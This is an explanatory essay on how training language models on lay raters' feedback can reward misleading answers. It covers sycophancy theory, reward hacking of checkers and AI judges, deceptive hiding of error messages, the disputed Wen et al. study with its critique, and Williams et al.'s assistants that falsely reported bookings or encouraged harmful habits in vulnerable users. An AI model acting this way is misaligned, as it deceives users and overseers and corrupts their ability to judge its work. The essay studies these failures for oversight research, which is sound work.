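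Raters' preference for polish makes explanations less correct when the model's polished explanations are more likely to be wrong, for instance because the true account needs caveats that the false one doesn't. The preference does no such harm when correct and wrong explanations are equally likely to be polished. If, before training, half of each are polished, then training with β = 0.5 raises the share of correct explanations from 50% to 88%, exactly as it would if raters ignored polish.

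Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this condition. They study sycophancy, meaning the endorsement of a false belief that the user has expressed. Optimal training makes any such behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the answers the earlier model would write. Under light optimisation, the condition is that answers with the behaviour score higher on average. Under heavy optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change, as the polished errors do in the table. If the earlier model almost always corrects the user, training has little sycophancy to amplify.

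Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Under light optimisation, the bias towards agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and the average can still favour correction, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the optimum. If raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the bias must exceed the error this causes for the result to hold.

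They tested the condition on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. On the rest, they mostly gave corrections the higher score. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second, as the theory predicts.

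Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will favour answers that repeat it. The conjecture is untested, but it would apply to thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a related argument about shifts in the rater's own state, whose effects on ratings a reward model could learn in the same way.

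*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) argues that even when feedback is biased on only some cases, optimisation shifts weight towards those cases and so widens the gap between the reward and the real goal.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A similar penalty for incorrect explanations would require a reliable way to detect incorrectness, and a developer who had one would not need to rely on lay raters.

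### Why more raters don't help

The classic argument for asking more people is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%. Then a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each of 101 raters is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

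If 101 raters judge independently and each is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Lay raters can easily be below 50% on the questions that matter. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read an incorrect explanation were right 35% of the time. If each rater had that chance of being right on every such claim, the majority of 101 would be right about one time in a thousand.

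In the example with polish, each rater is more than 50% likely to pick the correct account when both are equally polished, but less than 50% likely when the wrong one is more polished. The majority vote of a large group would therefore almost always be correct in the first case and wrong in the second, and asking more people would make both results more certain.

Majority votes can make the reward worse. If 45% of raters choose the correct account and the developer trains on each choice separately, the wrong account's reward is about 0.2 points higher, however many people take part. If the developer instead trains on the majority verdicts of groups of 101, the wrong account wins 84% of the time and its reward is about 1.7 points higher. With β = 0.5, training then favors the wrong account by a factor of about 29, up from about 1.5 with separate choices. In Epping and colleagues' study, majority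 votes also missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did.

The theorem also requires independent raters, and Dooskin's practitioners were not independent. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) separates random from shared error in its analysis of learning from M imperfect sources over K rounds. One term in its regret bound, √(K/M), reflects random error and shrinks as sources are added. The other is the sources' total departure from an ideal rater, and averaging doesn't remove a departure they all share.

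Adding raters with different blind spots would help more than adding raters who share the same ones. But a pharmacist among 101 raters has only one vote, unless the developer already knows to give that vote more weight.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

When a rater or an AI judge accepts or rejects single answers, accepting a wrong answer affects training differently from rejecting a correct one. (In a comparison, the two mistakes occur together, because choosing the wrong explanation means rejecting the right one.) Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections "only withhold reward from good answers". A model that misses a reward for one correct explanation can still earn it for another that the rater accepts. But if the rater accepts some type of wrong explanation, the model can earn full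 reward by writing more of that type, and the reward then gives it no incentive to improve.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to do sums with several decimal numbers, and planted errors in the automatic checker that graded their answers. With a perfect checker, the models went from about 20% correct to 90%. Rejecting correct answers in a common format only delayed this improvement. Even when the checker rejected every answer written in English, the models eventually learned to do the sums. One switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

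False acceptances lowered the accuracy the models eventually reached. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about the fiftieth training step, and the models stopped improving well short of 90%. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models again levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the models began to write imitation computer code and make up its output.

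The two words differed in the behaviour that came with them. "Certainly" can open a correct calculation, whereas the imitation code replaced the calculation. Egashira and colleagues measure this by how far the true quality of answers containing the word is above or below average. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar condition, and both depend on whether the rewarded feature goes with good answers or bad ones.

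The initial error rate did not predict the damage well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten mostly repaired the damage where the models had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. If this carries over to explanations, a modest share of expert ratings could undo the effects of some kinds of lay error but not others.

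Theory supports, with exceptions, the idea that scoring an answer too high does more harm than scoring it too low. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that scoring an answer too low usually does little harm if its score falls below the model's current average, unless it was the best answer available. The error can even help when the answer is mediocre, because the model might otherwise settle on it. Scoring a bad answer too high can lead to reward hacking or slow down learning, though it hardly matters if the model almost never writes that answer. The proofs assume a simplified model, a single prompt and exactly calculated training steps. However, *TinyV* (2025) shows that rejecting correct answers also slows learning.

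If errors are random, the asymmetry largely disappears. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that the outcome then depends on

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (false acceptance rate)

so that a percentage point of either mistake counts the same. If J is above 0, the model ends up as accurate as it would with perfect rewards, only later. If J is below 0, it gets steadily worse. By this rule, a rater who accepts 90% of correct explanations and 70% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.2 and will eventually train the model to be right, provided that it sometimes writes a correct explanation to begin with. But the rule assumes that the model can't influence the error rates. If it can learn to write wrong explanations that this rater accepts 95% of the time, J turns negative.

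Repeatedly accepting the same wrong answers doesn't always do visible harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on programming problems using either the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs every time, or a stricter set of about 105 per problem. After 400 steps, the model trained on the weaker tests was 0.2 percentage points behind on new problems, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. Nearly half of the programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the stricter ones contained real bugs, but they didn't become more common during training.

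One likely reason is that the models had no common trick to learn. In the largest group of these errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. Polish and length are easier to learn, because a model can add them to any explanation. The training was also short and the models were small, and Zhang limits the claims to that scale.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also make systematic errors because they don't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software by typing commands, while the rater sees only a log of the output. The rater has to guess from the log what happened, so RLHF rewards whatever looks best in the log.

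In one of their examples, an assistant trying to install software can add a command that hides error messages. The numbers here are invented. Leaving the software uninstalled is worth 0. An attempt to install it succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 and failure is worth −4, or −5 if the assistant hides the errors, because the user will find the failure harder to repair. An attempt is therefore worth 1 on average with visible errors and 0.5 with hidden errors.

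After a hidden failure the log is empty, so the rater can't tell whether the attempt failed or the assistant never tried. If the rater assigns probability q to a hidden failure, they will value an empty log at −5q and the policy of hiding errors at 3 − 2.5q on average. The policy's value is above 1, the value of showing errors, whenever q is below 0.8. Even a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 75% likely will therefore reward hiding errors more than showing them.

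Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant makes the rater overestimate its results more than the best possible behaviour would, so it looks better. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The other failure is overjustification, in which the assistant reduces the rater's underestimation but does worse overall. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a distrustful rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped it. Training then favours a long, detailed log, even though the rater would rather not read one.

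Lang and colleagues prove that if ratings lead to behaviour that isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look optimal to the rater, at least one of these two failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula according to what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues consider the last assumption optimistic because real people are less consistent. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but this is unrealistic.

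A lay rater is in a similar position when judging an explanation. The rater can read the whole text but can't see whether the enzyme slows down. Leaving out a doubt about the mechanism would be a form of deceptive inflation if it led the rater to think the matter was settled. Padding a sound account to reassure a sceptical rater would be overjustification if it made the account less useful.

A developer who knew what raters believe when they see each log could account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues did this with simulated raters in four small tests, and in three of them the assistant learned the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed to teach it. In the fourth, the assistant still learned to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater with or without the command that hides errors, so the developer can't learn how much the rater would mind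 the command, even from unlimited ratings.

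## Whether training on such ratings makes models misleading

If raters reward explanations for seeming right, training could make wrong explanations more convincing. The mathematics shows when this would happen, but whether it does happen is an empirical question. People who worry about it often run three claims together:

1. Training on fallible ratings gives a model an incentive to mislead the people who rate it.
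2. This incentive has already changed the behaviour of systems that the public uses.
3. The effect is large in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators do the rating.

The evidence is strong for the first claim, fair for the second and weak for the third. The most direct test of the third had real people judge a model's answers, and it has drawn serious criticism.

### An experiment with real raters

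Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem.

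For the questions about passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other, more general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to prompts the users write. The coding problems had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers used an automatic stand-in that rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves. The stand-in's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with one another's (0.59 versus 0.63).

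Then 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. They could consult the passage but had three minutes, far less than it takes to read one. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and none of the raters knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. These raters lacked time rather than knowledge, but like lay raters they had to decide without fully checking the answer.

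| | Passages, reward from similar judgments | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was right, so greater accuracy explains almost none of the rise in approval. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first column and 18.3 in the last, the two figures that Wen and colleagues give in their summary.

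The 58.5% error rate in the first column is higher than people would have had by accepting every answer, since about half of the model's answers about passages were right. People must therefore have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. They had become readier to accept wrong answers and had also lost what little ability they had to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. People judging passages used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. The change in the averages also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the column, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

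In their comments, raters noted that before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently, so it made fewer of the mistakes that a reader can catch without outside knowledge. The statistics and quotations it invented were also more believable. Its programs became harder to read, and raters relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests a rater wrote for it but only 26.8% of the official ones.

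When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, it gave more right answers and the false acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that the larger rise came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. It doesn't establish how closely that reward resembled real RLHF, which the critics focused on.

### What the critics found

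Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's code had major bugs. When the reward models scored an answer about a passage, they were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check the argument against the text and could only reward it for sounding good.

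The model in training also received little of each passage, because the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the questions could still be answered from the shortened passages. By its estimate, 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the test questions could not. A model in this position has little chance of learning to be right, so it can increase its reward almost only by arguing better. When the critics ran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

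They then repaired one of the three settings, which used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model in training reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With the original code, the reward had risen while accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had found. After the repairs, both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

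Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model and prompts with the passages still missing or cut. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement required the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the fall in the original experiment depended partly on the older model or the particular instructions.

The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task. They found that the task's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to read. They say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

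In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend leaving out the passage as a deliberate choice. They argue that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that earlier experiments on debate also used judges who had not read the passage. They add that shortening long texts is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to do without it. They call the deception unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded deception directly, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

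The comparison with debate is only partly convincing. The critics say judges in the debate experiments had other help, such as software that confirmed whether a quotation appeared in the passage. The reply also justifies using uninformed raters better than it justifies training an uninformed model. A company might well use raters who don't know the answer, but it would try to avoid training a model on questions the model has no means of answering. The critics also object that the paper never mentions these features of the design. That is a little unfair about the reward model, because an appendix lists its inputs and they don't include a passage.

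### What remains of the finding

The figures for passages are no longer usable as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They still support a narrower conclusion, that training can produce arguments that fool real people when the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from a wrong one. Those people could read the passage and took no part in the training, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one reward model.

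The result for programs has held up better, but the reward there did not come from people's ratings. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests, buggy programs that passed the tests did not become more common. Zhang counted bugs but did not study whether people found them harder to spot.

After the repaired run, the model is right 72% of the time, but it could still argue more convincingly for its remaining errors than it used to. Only another human study could show whether it does. If people accepted 70% of those errors, the rate after training in the original experiment, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions. That is fewer than the 24% or so before training, even though people would be more likely to accept each error.

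Neither team tested the situation closest to the antibiotic question, in which the model was trained on plenty of pharmacology and the rater has read none. An experiment could imitate it by giving the model the whole passage in training and withholding it from the reward model. Wen and colleagues restricted the passage for both the model and the reward model, and Chandna and colleagues either restored it for both or restricted it for both. So we don't know whether a model that could answer correctly would learn to do so when the rater can't tell if an answer is correct, or would learn to be persuasive instead.

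### Strong evidence that the incentive exists

The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped demonstrate this incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). The researchers had language models play users who gave an assistant a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then retrained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times.

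In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. The simulated users tended to react badly to being told of an error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. Lang and colleagues give a similar example of an assistant that hides its error messages, but here the behaviour emerged from training a real language model.

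In another scenario, users talked to the assistant as if to a therapist. When only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits, the assistant learned to recognise those users from details about their character and to encourage such habits only in them. It still gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a developer who looked at average behaviour would have seen very little wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

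The researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users, so these results show that training can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness, but not how many real people have one. The researchers also used scenarios in which they expected trouble.

Training for satisfaction can also make what a model tells people depend less on what it has read. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small model as a shopping assistant before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a certain feature and could see only the products' prices. The assistant had information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, information showing that it didn't, or no information either way.

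| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the share of positive claims that the assistant's information supported fell from about 73% to 39%. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had come to match those beliefs less closely. They concluded that the model had not simply become confused. The test used invented shopping scenarios and another AI model classified the claims, but a few misclassified answers could not explain a rise from 12% to 68%.

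Models can learn to exploit AI judges too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school maths problems, using AI judges that had no reference answers. With one judge, the share of new answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In a typical answer that another judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

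The less accurate the judge, the more the models fooled it. After about 20 training steps, the weakest judges accepted half of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected. The most accurate judge usually took several times as many steps to reach that point. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model being trained, so a judge can be larger than the model it rates and still be exploitable.

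Wang left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which probably made exploitation easier. Rewarding true correctness raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the lack of improvement can't be due only to the judges. Still, these experiments used different tasks and sources of feedback, and in each of them training led to answers that earned undeserved approval.

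### One well-documented case in public use

The main evidence that the incentive has affected a deployed system is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

In its later, fuller account, OpenAI says that user approval affected the update twice, as part of the reward and in the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

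The influence of user feedback on the release decision is better established than its influence on training, because OpenAI explained why it released the model but had changed several things in training at once. The company had a reasonable motive for training on user ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the model.

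This is fair evidence for the second claim, though it is one company's account of one update and concerns flattery and validation rather than false explanations. People can notice when a chatbot praises them too much, and OpenAI could see within about two days that something was wrong. But if the update had made ChatGPT's accounts of drug interactions slightly more convincing and slightly less accurate, most users would have had no way to notice.

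### Weak evidence about ordinary annotators

Sycophancy research also offers some evidence about paid annotators. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing data on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues report that the raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The ratings were therefore biased, but this doesn't show how far training on them changed the assistants.

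Shapira and colleagues say that most of the work since then is observational and doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. In their own tests, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before. But their results for reward models show that the same ratings can make a model more or less likely to agree with mistakes, depending on the question.

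There is also reason to expect models to manipulate annotators less than they manipulate users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Unless annotators write their own prompts, the model can therefore learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. But this gives little protection against the problem of lay raters. Most people don't know what the antibiotic does to the enzyme, and a model can exploit that gap without information about a particular rater.

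InstructGPT shows that RLHF with human annotators can make a model more truthful when the annotators can check its answers. The experiments that found large harmful effects used small models, and most used rewards from simulated users, AI judges or a reward model without the information it needed. None of them gives a usable estimate of the effect in a current commercial system, where human ratings are only part of the reward.

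The third claim is therefore weakly supported, but the effect may not be small, since it would be easy to miss. Wen and colleagues note that developers often check a new model by reading a few of its answers, and that developers can be fooled too. They also tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than chance on flawed programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF.

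Standard tests don't reliably detect the problem either. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse than before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer can check whether a rise in approval reflects better answers by having people judge answers to questions whose correct answers are known, and comparing how often they accept wrong answers before and after training.

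## Critiques and other help for the rater

If raters accept more wrong answers after the model is trained than before, the developer can try to help them judge better instead of replacing them. It can show them a critique, a short text describing what is wrong with an answer. In the antibiotic example, a second model wrote a note that pointed the rater to one line of the leaflet. The developer can also train the first model to write explanations that are easier to check. Both methods have worked in experiments, but mostly on tasks where the raters could have checked the answers themselves with more time.

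### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Critiques may help raters recognise flaws they wouldn't have found themselves. A rater has to read all of a long article to be sure that a summary of it contains no mistakes. But if a critique quotes the sentence that the summary gets wrong, the rater can check just that sentence.

This claim is easily confused with the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A completed sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve. The two claims are often both true, but they fail in different cases.

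Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct program for the same problem. A critique could still help if it includes an input for which the program gives the wrong output, because anyone who can run the program can then confirm the flaw.

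Even when someone points out a flaw, a rater will find it hard to recognise if that takes knowledge they lack. A pharmacist might well find it easier to check an account of the drug interaction than to write one, but a lay rater who reads a critique of that account still can't tell whether the critique or the account is wrong.

Critiques are also better at showing that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A rater who sees no convincing critique has to trust that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

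### Measuring help against expertise

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed sandwiching, a way to test whether help can replace expertise. As *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, researchers choose a model whose ability lies between that of lay people and experts. Lay people then try to get correct answers with the model's help. The experts take part only at the end, when the researchers use their answers to score the lay people's.

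One useful measure is the share of the gap between lay people and experts that the help closes:

share of gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − lay accuracy) / (expert accuracy − lay accuracy)

If lay people are right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the help closes (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap between lay people and experts.

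This number can be misleading if the model is right 75% of the time, because lay people who copied all its answers would also recover half of the gap while accepting all its mistakes. A study therefore has to compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the model alone.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered exam questions and questions about stories with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The instructions suggested asking it for quotations and then searching the story for them, and asking for the best arguments for and against each option. They also suggested resetting the conversation often, because the chatbot tended not to contradict its earlier mistakes. People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone.

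Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this result. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right, though perhaps only because they talked longer about harder questions. This pattern suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot's answers to the rest.

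That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at judging answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 60% right, both on those questions and on the rest. If the person uses the model's answers only for the questions they don't know, they score 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. If a better model also knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. This explanation does not cover the questions about stories, where people and the chatbot may have had different reading skills to combine.

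Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment using questions about medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Lay people were unlikely to know the answers. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, talking to an older OpenAI model about each one. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right for exactly three of the four.

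People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, compared with 75% for the model alone. Assuming experts are always right, the conversations closed about 36% of the gap between unaided people and experts, while copying the model would have closed 44%. The half of participants who first read arguments for both options were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

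The participants got the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants led the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

### Critiques of summaries and code

In an early test of critiques at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to list the faults in summaries of passages up to a few thousand words long. Some saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt or edit them, while others worked without them. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. For each passage, one writer also wrote a deliberately misleading summary and recorded the flaw they had planted.

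| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The critiques clearly helped, though people still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of criticisms to be valid with critiques as without. But people with critiques made more criticisms in total, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Most of the additional criticisms concerned minor faults, often something the summary had left out.

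These raters had the source text in front of them, as did the contractors who rated InstructGPT's summaries. The experiment therefore shows that critiques can reduce how much raters have to read, but not that critiques can replace an expert such as a pharmacist.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' critiques improved faster than their summaries. They saw no strong reason to expect this trend to hold in general. They also found signs that models could detect flaws they didn't describe in a critique, and no clear sign that larger models were better at describing the flaws they detected. When a model leaves out a flaw it has detected, a lay rater would get either no warning or a warning without a description of the flaw to check.

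*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the same idea to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered programs. They also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. The researchers needed these separate ratings because one critique can correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another contains no mistakes but raises only trivial complaints. The first is probably more useful to a programmer who can test both claims, but it could mislead someone who can't.

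Developers need answers with known flaws to measure how often a critic is right. FindTheFlaws, which Recchia and others published in 2025, collects long answers in fields such as medicine and Lojban. Experts have marked the errors in these answers.

### What happens when the critic is wrong

How much a rater adds to a critic's judgment depends on whether the rater can check the critiques. Suppose, for example, that a critic describes a real flaw in 80% of wrong explanations and an invented flaw in 30% of correct ones. A lay rater who can't check the critiques and rejects every explanation that gets one will accept 70% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, which is much better than lay people managed alone in the studies above. But the critic's own d′ is the same, so the developer could have used the critic as an AI judge and left out the rater.

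If 90% of the explanations are correct, more than three quarters of the critiques in this example describe an invented flaw. A rater who can look up each claimed flaw will dismiss most of the invented ones and still reject most of the wrong explanations. The critique then adds something beyond an AI judge's verdict, because the rater makes a check that the critic didn't.

Elasky and colleagues found that critiques help AI judges under similar conditions. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. A single critique made the judge more accurate in three of five pairs of models. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

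In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by one of these judges. The judge had done some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of them when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. A critique can therefore reduce checking, although five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule and people may behave differently.

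In the same experiment, the stronger model in all five pairs was better at checking answers than at producing them, but in two of the pairs its critiques didn't help.

### Research that makes people surer of wrong answers

Raters who can check claims may still check the wrong ones because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A rater who knows that a model is usually right starts out believing its answer, and may interpret the evidence in its favour.

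Recchia and colleagues studied this in a second experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on surgery, law and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

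The model was right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time without the list of questions and 73% with it. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. A wrong explanation usually contains many true claims. Someone who looked up the false account of the antibiotic might confirm that the liver has such an enzyme, that the two drugs interact and that the danger is bleeding, but none of these facts bears on whether the antibiotic speeds the enzyme up.

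The experiment doesn't prove that confirmation bias caused the errors. Misleading evidence online may have supported some wrong answers, and it would have persuaded an unbiased reader too. Ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answers were also right 73% of the time, so seeing the answers didn't clearly lower accuracy overall. Their scores varied widely, however. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 58% and 50%.

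The lists of research questions were also a weak form of help. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A good critique would identify which claim to doubt, whereas these lists mostly suggested things to look up. In Recchia and colleagues' Lojban example, two of the six suggestions were to look up the two words the answer depended on. The other four raised more general doubts or concerned parts of the sentence that were the same in both options.

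Hiding the model's answer until people have formed their own view can reduce confirmation bias, but this is difficult in RLHF because people are rating the answer itself. Participants in this study recorded a probability first, but that was not enough to prevent the rise in confidence. Recchia and colleagues add that evaluators may be able to guess a model's answer even when they can't see it. For example, someone testing whether a generally impressive model is trustworthy may already expect it to pass.

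They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped people do better than just reading a leading modern model's argument for the answer it had chosen. Many studies instead assign the model a side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Believing the model is then a poor strategy, which makes other methods look better by comparison.

### Training a model to write checkable explanations

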